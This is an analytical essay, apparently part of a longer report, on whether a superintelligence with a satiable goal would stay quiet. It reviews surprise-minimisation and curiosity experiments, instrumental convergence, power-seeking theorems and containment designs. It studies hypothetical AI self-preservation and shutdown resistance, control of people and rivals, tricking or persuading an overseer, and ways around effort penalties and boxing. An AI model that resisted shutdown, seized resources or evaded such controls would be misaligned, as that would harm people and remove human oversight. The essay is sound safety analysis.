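This worked well in several games. The agent learned to seek surprise in a maze and found the exit, and it learned to avoid surprise in *Tetris* and kept the blocks from piling up. On a large 32-by-32 Butterflies grid, it avoided surprise by catching more than half of the butterflies. On the small grid, however, it learned to keep away from them. Random movement already caught most of the butterflies there, so the agent could make at least as much difference by leaving them alone.

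An agent like this chooses quiet or excitement depending on which lets it change its experience more. A superintelligence could probably change its experience a great deal in either direction, so its choice would be hard to predict from a test in a smaller world.

### Curiosity that ends early

The machine built to find the longest-lasting paint shows what it would take for curiosity to run out early. Its designers have given it a fixed list of possible answers, which limits what it can learn, and it gets no credit for inventing new paints and investigating them. Each test also lowers its score by an amount that stays the same as the machine becomes more capable. The designers have to build this penalty into the score because they can't rely on effort or scarcity to limit testing.

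These conditions are realistic for a small agent with a narrow job, but much less so for an AI that a company has trained to make discoveries, since its usefulness depends on finding questions that nobody put on a list. That kind of curiosity is unlikely to run out soon, even if the AI's other wants were easy to satisfy.

### Whether a curious agent need harm anyone

Endless curiosity could still be harmless. A superintelligence could learn a great deal by reading, asking questions and looking through telescopes, and it might value people because they are harder to predict than inanimate objects.

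The butterfly example shows why relying on this is risky. Furutanpey and Dustdar report that PRIME caught the butterflies mainly for the novelty. Its record of familiar situations included how many of the six butterflies were left, so each catch took it into a situation it had seen less often.

Curiosity can also give an agent a reason to protect itself. Burda and colleagues did not reward their game-playing agents for staying alive, but the agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. An AI that expected to learn nothing after being switched off would have a similar reason to resist shutdown.

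The reward doesn't depend on whether a way of finding something out is harmful. Suppose a superintelligence wants the answer to a yes-or-no question about someone, with even odds, and people answer such questions correctly 90 per cent of the time. Asking would yield 0.37 nats of information. A forced brain scan that settled the question would yield 0.69, so an agent that cared only about information would choose the scan. If the designers subtracted half a nat from the reward for the harm, it would ask instead. But if one scan could answer a thousand unrelated questions of this kind, it would yield 693 nats, against 368 for asking them all, and the agent would choose the scan despite the half-nat penalty.

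## Check whether its surroundings will leave it undisturbed

A machine that has painted its car and has nothing left to learn may still have to deal with rain, rust and burglars. The room in the original dark room objection stays dark by itself, so an agent can rest there without doing anything. Few real places stay the same without upkeep. Roofs leak and batteries lose capacity, so an agent that wants things to stay as they are has to act against whatever would change them.

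### A reward for familiar surroundings

The clearest experiment on this comes from Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Their agent has no task. Its reward is ln p(s), where s is the current state of its world and p(s) is the probability of that state under a model of the states it has seen so far. Training works as follows:

1. An episode begins, and the agent records the first state.
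2. The agent chooses an action based on the current state, the model's parameters and the number of states it has seen.
3. The world changes, partly because of the action and partly by itself.
4. The agent receives the log probability that its model gave to the new state.
5. It adds the new state to its record and refits the model.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode ends. A standard learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour towards higher total reward, and the next episode begins with an empty record.

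The agent can see the model's parameters, so it can learn to make future states familiar as well as seek out states that already are.

In *Tetris*, the model stores the share of past boards in which each square of a small board was full. If a square has been full a tenth of the time, the reward for it is ln 0.9, or about −0.1, when it is empty and ln 0.1, or about −2.3, when it is full. A three-square piece that settles on such squares lowers the reward by about 6.6 a turn until the stored shares adjust. Completing a row empties the squares again.

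After training, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing. It did as well as an agent that Berseth and colleagues had trained with a penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied heaps of blocks, and their scores fell over time. The surprise minimiser learned to dodge fireballs in two games based on the shooter *Doom*. A simulated two-legged robot that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground. Another learned to stay on a pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw boxes at it, whereas the novelty-seeking robots jumped off.

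These agents had much the same objective as the agent Thornton expected to sit still in the dark, but their environments kept changing, so they developed skills and used them constantly.

In one test, enemies chased the agent through one side of a haunted house. The other side had a safe room, similar to a dark room, but the doors leading to it moved in each episode. The trained agent searched for the doors, accepting more surprise early on for much less later, which is the trade-off Seth and colleagues described in their reply to the dark room objection. However, the agent didn't explore enough to find the room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. So the experiment supports only part of that reply. Lower surprise in the long run gave the agent a reason to keep searching once it had learned that searching led to the safe room, but it needed another reward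 to learn this.

### Where an agent can idle

The agents also learned to avoid surprise by ending the game. In *Doom* they learned to die as soon as possible, because each new life began in a similar, predictable state. Burda and colleagues' curious agents had avoided death for the same reason. In *Tetris* the agents could quickly stack the pieces in a single tower and lose. Berseth and colleagues made the *Doom* player invulnerable during training and let each *Tetris* episode continue after a loss, so the agent that played near-perfect *Tetris* could not end the game by losing.

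Berseth and colleagues measured how much a world changes by itself by comparing the entropy of the states reached by an agent that acted at random, one that minimised surprise and one that sought novelty. The entropy gap is the novelty seeker's entropy minus the random agent's, plus the surprise minimiser's entropy minus the random agent's. In a static world, random behaviour produces little variety, so the surprise minimiser can't reduce it much but the novelty seeker can increase it a lot, and the gap is positive. In an unstable world, random behaviour produces about as much variety as seeking novelty does, and the surprise minimiser can reduce it a lot, so the gap is negative.

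| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimiser minus random | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| *Doom*, defending a line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| *Tetris* | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| *Carnival* | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| *Gravitar* | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

*Berzerk* is the closest of these to a dark room, because the surprise minimiser barely improved on random behaviour. *Gravitar* also has a positive gap, but only because the novelty seeker raised entropy by more than the surprise minimiser cut it. The surprise minimiser still cut entropy by more than twice as much there as it did in *Tetris*. Its column is therefore a better guide than the total to whether an agent has anything to gain by acting.

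Even that column compares the agent with one that acts at random, not one that does nothing. A random agent causes some of its own surprises and can avoid them by stopping. A better test for a satisfied machine would be to leave it switched off in its garage for a year and see how much changes.

Later experiments confirm that the surroundings matter. Hugessen and colleagues trained a plain surprise minimiser that stood still in a maze where nothing else moved. When butterflies were flying around, it chased and caught them. Design details matter too. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, found that surprise minimisation beat four other methods at *Freeway*, a video game where the player has to cross a busy road, but Hugessen and colleagues' version scored zero. Berseth and colleagues had warned that the agent's behaviour depends strongly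 on what its designers include in the state.

The reward doesn't always produce caution, either. Real mice often wait at the entrance to a new area when they can't see whether a predator is there. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), a simulated agent didn't reproduce this behaviour when given a surprise-minimising reward. But the paper's formula for the reward has a minus sign that would make the agent seek surprise. Unless that is a misprint, the result is weak evidence against surprise minimisation.

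*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a test in which agents could not get by for long by idling. They would live among predators and prey, and each agent's energy level would affect how much it could do. Researchers could see which rewards led an agent to keep its energy steady. A superintelligence that had to maintain its power supply would be in a similar position, though if it ran on a good solar panel, it would have much less to do than a predator.

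### Hiding from change and preventing it

An agent can avoid a disturbance by hiding from it or by stopping it. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, explain the difference with a goat that wanders about near the agent. Suppose the goat spends equal time in each of sixteen fields:

- An agent that wants only predictable sights can face a wall and ignore the goat.
- An agent that wants to be certain where everything is can follow the goat. It doesn't mind the goat moving as long as it can keep track of it.
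- An agent that wants the world itself to stay in a few familiar states gains little by following. The goat still visits sixteen fields, so the entropy of its position over time is ln 16, or 2.8 nats. Fencing it into one field reduces this to zero.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested these objectives in a simulation with an empty room and a room full of moving particles, which the agent could stop by tagging them. The agent rewarded for predictable observations often retreated to the empty room. An agent rewarded for information found the particles and watched them. Agents rewarded for a stable world, including the parts they couldn't see, sought out the particles and stopped them.

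In a *Doom* arena, one of the agents whose goal was a stable world made its surroundings quiet by shooting the monsters in front of it, then kept its view on the area it had cleared.

Such an agent may stay still if its model leaves out the things that move, because it then has no reason to control them. This offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, which would presumably know a lot about the world beyond its immediate surroundings. If it wanted that world to be stable, it would have a reason to control far more than the things near it.

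Fickinger and colleagues added an opponent. Two programs took turns controlling the same simulated body, with one trying to surprise the other and the other trying to avoid surprise. At first, the program avoiding surprise learned to go to a dark room. Its opponent learned to take the body back to a room full of random changes. The program avoiding surprise then learned to pick up a key and lock the door. Without an opponent, a program trained to avoid surprise in the same world stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall.

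People can also be a source of surprise. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, simulated a controller that set energy prices for office workers. They gave it a small extra reward for minimising surprise, which here meant making the workers' energy use vary less from day to day. With a weight of 0.12 on this reward, the controller learned good prices in about half the time, and energy use became steadier. A weight of 0.01 made no noticeable difference, and weights of 0.25 and above gave worse results than no extra reward.

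This is a benign example, since the controller could only change prices and its main goal was to save money. But it couldn't hide from the workers, so it reduced its surprise by making them more predictable. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with their stability objective would probably learn to trap or disable one another. Without safeguards, such a robot might also trap or destroy living things, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its future uncertainty more.

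### Guarding something forever

These agents wanted stability for its own sake, but an AI that doesn't care about surprise may still want to protect something. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI wants to defend even one thing until the end of time, it will prefer to spend the universe's resources on defences, in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. The same would go for a machine that wants its car to stay red. (It might also doubt that the car is really red, which the next check covers.)

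The strength of this motive depends on how long the car has to stay red. If the yearly risk of losing it is r, its chance of surviving T years is about e^(−rT). Suppose the risk is one in a million a year, and the machine can build defences that cut it to one in a hundred million.

| Years | Survival without defences | Survival with defences | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.9999999 | 0.00001 |
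| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 100 million | almost 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Over ten years, the defences hardly matter. Over a million years, the car will probably be lost without them but almost certainly won't be with them. Over a hundred million years, even the defended car will probably be lost, so the machine would want stronger defences.

If the car has to stay red forever, no fixed level of defence is enough, because under any constant risk the car will eventually stop being red. The machine has to keep improving its defences so that the risk falls fast enough for the total over all time to stay finite. If the risk starts at one in ten thousand per century and halves every century, the total is 0.0002, and the car stays red forever with a probability of about 0.9998.

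### What could limit the defences

One objection is that defences use resources and have diminishing returns. Suppose the yearly risk of failure is one in a million, n units of defence divide it by n, and each unit subtracts a millionth of a point from a score that is otherwise the probability of success. For a goal lasting T years, the machine does best with about √T units, as long as that many leave little total risk. That means about three units for a ten-year goal, a thousand for a million-year goal and roughly 31,000 for a billion-year goal. The machine always stops building at some point, but if the penalty per unit fell to a thousandth of its original size, it would build about thirty times as many.

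This objection works only if defence takes resources from something else the machine values. A machine that cares only about its car has no other use for steel or sunlight, so it loses nothing by turning them into walls. Its designers would have to add the penalty to its score, as they would for the machine that tests paints. An AI with many wants has other uses for steel, but it is also more likely to have at least one want that can never be fully satisfied.

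Expansion could also provoke opponents. Suppose building the stronger defences might start a war in which the machine loses its car. With a million-year goal, building them is worthwhile unless the chance of losing such a war is above about 63 per cent, whereas with a ten-year goal, a chance of one in 100,000 is enough to deter the machine. The threat of retaliation therefore works much better against an agent that plans a few years ahead than against one that plans for a million.

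Whether an AI stays quiet also depends on how powerful it is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that a general tendency to seek power doesn't predict what an agent will do in the many situations where no option clearly gives it more power than the others. The tendency is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent in that position would also have little to fear from opponents, so retaliation is most likely to deter an AI that is still weak enough to lose.

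Designers could instead shorten the machine's horizon by giving it an end date or making it value later years less. Thorstad discusses a conjecture that agents which value the future almost as much as the present tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The size of the discount matters in the red car example. Suppose the machine scores a point for each year the car stays red, and each year counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before. Its expected total is about 99.99 points without defences, and the defences add only 0.01. If each year counts for 99.9999 per cent as much as the one before, the defences raise the expected total from about 500,000 to 990,000.

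An AI that will stop caring about its goal at the end of the week has little reason to fortify itself, but it also has little reason to avoid a dangerous shortcut. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds that agents that can run out of resources may seek risk over a short horizon and become risk-neutral or risk-averse as the horizon lengthens. Suppose a cautious plan earns one point a day, while a reckless one earns two but has a 10 per cent chance each day of destroying the agent. If the agent has to stick to one plan, the reckless plan has the higher expected score over horizons of up to sixteen days, and the cautious plan has the higher score over longer ones.

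### People as a source of rivals

The red car calculation used a tiny yearly risk, which might be reasonable for aliens but not for people who have just built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might see people as a threat even if they had no wish to compete with it, because they could build a rival. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that people build a rival that takes the car. The car then has a 0.90 probability of surviving ten years. Removing that risk would raise the probability by almost 0.1, nearly ten thousand times as much as the defences did in the earlier ten-year example.

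An end date removes most of the motive for defence only if it comes before the serious threats do, so a ten-year horizon is too long if people could build a dangerous rival within ten years. If the goal ends in six hours, the same risk comes to about seven in a million.

*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that taking humanity apart would probably be easier for a superintelligence than protecting all its infrastructure from the next one people build. The essay considers the objection that people don't kill all the cows, and replies that the horse population fell sharply after the car was invented. Neither animal is a close match for humans in this argument, because neither could build a rival to its owners.

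The essay's comparison leaves out the milder option of stopping people from building another superintelligence. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, so an AI that could watch or control the factories that make them might prevent a rival without killing anyone. It would still be taking control from others, so it wouldn't be quiet. The rivalry argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect an AI to restrict what people can do than to kill them.

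People could also reduce the threat by agreeing not to build a rival. If the AI could check that they were keeping the agreement, it would gain less by interfering. Such an agreement would be hard to arrange among many companies and governments, since each might fear that another would break it first. It also wouldn't help if the AI found it easier to remove people than to keep checking on them, and didn't care which it did.

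## Work out whether more certainty or power would still help it

Even if nobody disturbs the machine's car, the machine could be wrong about the colour. Its camera might be faulty, or it might have painted the neighbour's car by mistake. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of such a mistake, it gives a probability of 0.999999 that the car is red, and anything that raises this probability improves its expected score.

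Bostrom made this argument in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use more resources to test whether all 32 met the specifications, and fix any that didn't. It could then test them again and again. Each batch of tests would be worth much less than the last, but the agent would keep testing, and acquiring resources to do so, unless another action had higher expected utility. The argument assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that acquiring resources has no relevant downside for it.

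Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion" in his later book, *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12* explains that an AI with an apparently limited goal could still turn most resources into infrastructure, to our detriment. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to an AI with many wants. They expect that if it could never be certain it had achieved one of them, it would prefer to use the universe's resources for tiny increases in its confidence.

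Bostrom's agent has no wish to dominate anyone. It wants 32 paperclips, and once it has them, all it has left to do is count them. *Superintelligence 12* also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who complains that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That may be fair to some of the stories, but it doesn't apply to this agent.

### The value of another check

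Checking whether a goal has been met doesn't cause it to be met, so a check improves the machine's expected score only if it might reveal a mistake that the machine could then correct. Bostrom says more generally, in another footnote, that information has no value to an agent if it would never change the agent's decisions, unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake.

Suppose the machine scores 1 if the car is red and 0 if it isn't. A check would reveal nine out of ten possible mistakes, and the machine would repaint the car if it found one. The check would therefore raise the probability of a red car from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, adding 0.0000009 points to the machine's expected score. The machine will carry out the check if doing so lowers its expected score by less than that in other ways. If the next check also catches nine tenths of the remaining mistakes, it adds another 0.00000009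 points.

All the machine's possible checks are worth at most 0.000001 points in total, because that is all the doubt they could remove. So if a takeover would set back any of the machine's other wants by more than that, it won't take over the world to make them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an AI that gives almost no weight to anything its checks would disrupt. A machine that cares only about its car meets that condition, but an AI with many wants might not.

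The machine also can't act on every doubt. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence might assign a significant probability to living in a computer simulation. If the car is simulated and the machine wants a real one, more cameras won't help, so this doubt gives it no reason to build them.

### Penalising effort

The simplest way to stop the checks is to subtract from the machine's score for each one. If a check subtracts a millionth of a point, even the first isn't worth making. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent achieves more with the same effort as it gets smarter and gains resources. If each check subtracts only a billionth of a point, the machine makes three, and if each subtracts a trillionth, it makes six.

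Even six checks could do harm, depending on what each involves. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with mature technology could colonise much of the observable universe by building and launching a single probe that copies itself. Self-copying also gets round a penalty on the machine's own work. If the penalty were a billionth of a point for each inspector it sent out, sending ten thousand would lose it 0.00001 points, more than it could gain by removing all its doubt. Designing one inspector that copies itself might lose it only 0.0000001 points and gain it up to 0.0000009. A penalty on effort can therefore lead the machine to prefer the plan that gets furthest out of control.

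Designers could instead give the AI a fixed ration of energy for all activity under its control, as one reader suggested in a comment on *Superintelligence 12*. This would stop the inspectors from multiplying if the designers could measure the energy use, but they would also have to decide which activity the AI controls. If it persuades a government to guard the car, for example, they would have to decide whether the soldiers' fuel counts toward the ration.

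Developers could also try to train an AI to show restraint by penalising it whenever it does more than a problem requires. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would produce only "something like a surface patch", which wouldn't survive in an AI capable of curing cancer. Their prediction is untested, since nobody has trained a superintelligence.

### A threshold of 0.99

A satisficer avoids the problem of endless checks because it doesn't look for the best plan. Suppose the machine accepts any plan that gives at least a 0.99 probability of a red car. Once it has painted the car, doing nothing gives 0.999999, so the machine can stop.

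However, seizing control of the city and posting guards around the garage gives 0.9999999, which also meets the threshold. That requirement gives the machine no reason to prefer either plan, so what it does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the threshold doesn't specify.

If the machine takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of, its behaviour depends on the order in which it thinks of them. If it chooses at random, a small share of bad plans can be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose a thousand plans are acceptable and ten of them involve seizing control. The machine then has a 1 per cent chance of picking one of those ten each time it chooses. If it chooses once a day, the chance that it picks one within a year is about 97 per cent.

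A better rule is to choose the acceptable plan that involves the least action. The machine would then do nothing whenever doing nothing was acceptable. This works for the car that has to be red this evening, but not for one that has to stay red for a million years. With the one-in-a-million yearly risk from the previous check, an undefended car has only a 0.37 probability of lasting that long, so doing nothing would not meet a threshold of 0.99. The machine would have to find the plan with the least action that did, and its designers would again have to define action in a way that properly counted the self-copying inspector.

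Setting the threshold too high can also give a satisficer a reason to seek more certainty. Designers who wanted a reliable machine might raise it to 0.9999999. Doing nothing would then no longer pass, and the satisficer would start running checks as Bostrom's agent does. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, a short page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a satisficer might accept a plan to build a less easily satisfied helper. The next check in this report covers that possibility.

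### Deadlines and discounts

If the car only has to be red at six this evening, the machine has no reason to check it after that. But it would also have no reason to shut down anything it had built. Suppose it releases a million inspection drones at half past five and they are still copying themselves at six. Recalling them wouldn't affect its score, so a machine that cared only about the car would leave them running, and they could continue long after the deadline.

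Valuing the future less is a weaker remedy than a deadline. In the previous check, a steep enough discount made defences hardly worth building. But Bostrom shows that if expansion is worthwhile for an agent, a constant discount won't stop it, because launching a probe later discounts the resources it uses and the benefit it brings by the same factor. If each year counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, a probe that takes ten years to return resources has to return about 11 per cent more than it used, whether it is launched today or in a hundred million years.

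### Ordinary plans chosen at random

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better plans that an ordinary agent might have chosen. It works as follows:

1. Start with a range of plans, each with the probability that, say, a person given the task would choose it.
2. Rank the plans by expected score.
3. Keep the best slice, such as the top 1 per cent by probability.
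4. Choose a plan from that slice at random, with likelier plans more likely to come up.

This limits how much the search for a high score can raise the chance of a strange plan. With a slice of 1 per cent, no plan can become more than a hundred times as likely as it was at the start. If people would choose a catastrophic plan one time in a million, the quantilizer chooses one at most one time in ten thousand, even if catastrophic plans score highest and an agent that maximised its score would always choose one.

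This is fairly reassuring for the red car. Most people would leave a freshly painted car alone, and few would plan to conquer the city. The best 1 per cent of their plans might involve a garage lock or a second coat of paint.

The guarantee covers a single choice. If the quantilizer made a new choice every day, a daily risk of one in ten thousand would add up to 63 per cent over ten thousand days, or about 27 years. The design also gets less safe as the task gets harder. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, the slice has to be about that narrow, and catastrophic plans that people choose one time in a million could fill all of it. A quantilizer is therefore safest on tasks an ordinary person could nearly do anyway, but people would build a superintelligence for harder ones.

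### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that would gain nothing from power over the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent cares only about rewards in the current episode. By the time it could affect anything outside, it has already received all the rewards it cares about.

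Cohen and colleagues noticed that this could fail. The agent might suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator typed. It would then have a reason to influence the outside world, and might try to trick the operator into starting something, once outside the room, that would tamper with the memory.

The proposed remedy is to give the agent a prior that favours world models needing little memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks outside events. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's prior probability by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1 and tracking the outside world takes 20 extra cells, the prior probability falls by a factor of 10²⁰.

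Cohen and colleagues prove that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably settle on harmless models eventually and keep to them. The proof assumes that dangerous models that predict accurately always need more memory than the true model does. Their evidence is that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, but those tasks are far simpler than modelling the whole world.

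The proof doesn't establish how many episodes the agent needs before it becomes safe. The algorithm has to simulate the entire world many times, so nobody could run it. Because the operator judges the answers, the agent has a reason to give convincing ones whether or not they are correct.

The agent also isn't satisfied, since it always wants more reward within the episode. If the operator opens the door early, the agent gets nothing for the remaining steps. With 40 steps left and an expected reward of 0.9 for each, it would lose 36 points, so it has a reason to persuade the operator to stay. Each episode has a time limit, so the agent can't keep the operator there forever.

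This design is the best of the five at removing the agent's motive to seek outside power, but it works by making the agent indifferent to everything outside the room. It therefore wouldn't suit a machine whose job is to look after a car.

### Drives and convergent means

Endless checking is one example of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the thesis in 2008, arguing that advanced AIs would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

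In Bostrom's version, the shared means are useful for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. They include surviving, acquiring resources, keeping the same goals, thinking better and improving technology.

Both versions of the thesis allow exceptions. Omohundro's drives are absent if someone has counteracted them. Bostrom accepts that even a superintelligence with no rivals might not develop a technology if it had no use for it, if developing it took too much effort, or if one of its final values forbade it. Agents that can't easily acquire resources, or that compete with equals, may also find that expanding isn't worth the effort. The thesis therefore applies best to an AI that can expand easily and without opposition.

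### Theorems about keeping options open

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Thorstad sets out their model. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent gets a reward that depends on which one it is in. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step, and the agent always follows the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

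power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can get by starting in s and acting as well as possible, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so the power of that state is the average reward of a single state, 0.5. An agent that can move freely between two places or stay put can settle in the better one, whose reward averages 0.67. With a hundred places, the best one's reward averages 0.99.

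Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. By "most", they mean most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. If the agent chooses between shutdown and the room with two places, the rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned in six ways. The room contains the best place in four of them, so the agent usually avoids shutdown.

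An easily satisfied agent gains much less from extra options. Suppose each state has a 0.99 chance of satisfying the agent fully, for a reward of 1, and otherwise gives 0. The shutdown state then has a power of 0.99, and the room with a hundred places has a power of nearly 1. The theorem still holds, but the extra options are worth only 0.01 on average, compared with 0.49 before.

One of Thorstad's three objections is that resisting shutdown is different from taking over the world. The conjecture in the previous check about far-sighted agents gathering resources comes from Turner and colleagues. Their theorems, however, concern only options, and an agent could keep its options open to save whales.

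For the next objection, Thorstad imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of two hundred harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. Dreamland has more states than the room with a hundred places, so the theorem now implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. If this is right, the danger is easy to avoid. But if it seems silly, because a sensible agent would see all those sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. I think a defender has to answer this by saying something about which states an agent would actually care about.

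The remaining objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad nearly became one. Similarly, if designers have given a machine a satiable goal, it doesn't matter that most shuffled versions of that goal would be dangerous. The objection is less helpful if the designers can't tell whether the machine has the goal they intended.

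### Power when the goal is unknown

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* needs fewer assumptions about rewards. An agent that maximises expected utility faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, which ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent's utilities for these outcomes are drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, can produce utilities in any range, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good.

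Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with the larger range. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position. The proof works by taking the best lottery in the smaller range and moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

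This is a general form of Bostrom's paperclip argument. The machine currently has a 0.999999 probability of ending up with a red car and a 0.000001 probability of any other outcome, and more power would let it shift some of that last millionth toward the red car. The result holds even for a satiable goal, provided failure still has some probability. But it shows only which position the agent prefers, not how strongly. The difference could be half a point of utility or a millionth of a point.

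Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, with the other nine at 1/12 each. The table gives the highest expected utility that two kinds of agent can get in each position.

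| Agent | Can rule out an outcome | Can boost an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, nine score 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants the power to bring about the one good outcome. We can't say which position an agent will choose without knowing which kind it is. A machine that is already satisfied is easy to please, so any further power it wants is likely to be protective.

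The ranking problem disappears when absolute power is available. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could be better for it, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Among many rivals, seeking power is risky and rules out some pleasant outcomes, such as a quiet private life. The thesis therefore predicts more about a superintelligence that could take over than about one AI among many equals.

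Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, and the satisfied machine is an extreme case. If control of the city would raise its chance of success from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, it should refuse any attempt that has more than about a nine-in-ten-million chance of making it lose the car.

More power for one agent also doesn't have to mean less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. A machine could likewise have complete control over the colour of its own car without taking anything from people who don't mind the colour.

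*Instrumental Convergence?* similarly considers a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that this randomness gives the thesis only weak support. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that random desires bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. Thorstad adds that, on Gallow's account, a bias towards keeping options open might even favour leaving people in charge of their own lives, since disempowering them would give the AI fewer agents to interact with.

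### From useful to pursued

Thorstad mainly objects that the usual statement of instrumental convergence moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Pursuing some power is also very different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently, and most people who want a salary don't want to rule the world.

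An agent can pass up an action that would serve one of its goals, but only if it has a reason to. In the bank example, Thorstad's other values give him that reason. A machine that cares only about its car has no such values, so it would take over the city if doing so made the car safer and had no drawbacks for the car. Thorstad's argument is more reassuring about an AI with many wants, provided some of them count in our favour.

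Thorstad thinks that an AI trained on a lot of human writing would probably have such values. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do if it could carry one out.

Thorstad also discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When it was put in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects broader training to make such errors rarer. A similar error could turn a satiable goal into an insatiable one if a machine rewarded for getting one car red came to value the act of painting instead of the red car.

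### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin challenges an earlier step in the argument. Sharadin writes that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. So Bostrom needs an account of what promoting a goal involves.

An action seems to promote a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition needs a baseline. Sharadin favours comparing one action with another. Suppose Artie will get a job only if he does nothing, because any further contact would annoy the employer. Doing nothing rather than sending an email promotes his goal. If the baseline were always doing nothing, then doing nothing could never promote a goal, though it clearly promotes Artie's.

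An alarming claim about what would promote a goal can be harmless, depending on the alternative it is compared with. Whatever Brett wants, he will probably do better by eating people than by eating poison, but this makes him a danger to his neighbours only if he has nothing else to eat. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources would promote almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an AI will rarely have to choose between the two. The worrying claim is that extreme resources are better than moderate ones, and Sharadin argues that for many goals this is false. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

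It is a strong claim that someone with a single dollar is "just as likely" to get the gum as a millionaire, because a millionaire who dropped a dollar down a drain could still buy it. If the extra money raises the chance of success by even one in a billion, then having it promotes the goal on Sharadin's own account, and Bostrom's argument holds for gum as well as paperclips.

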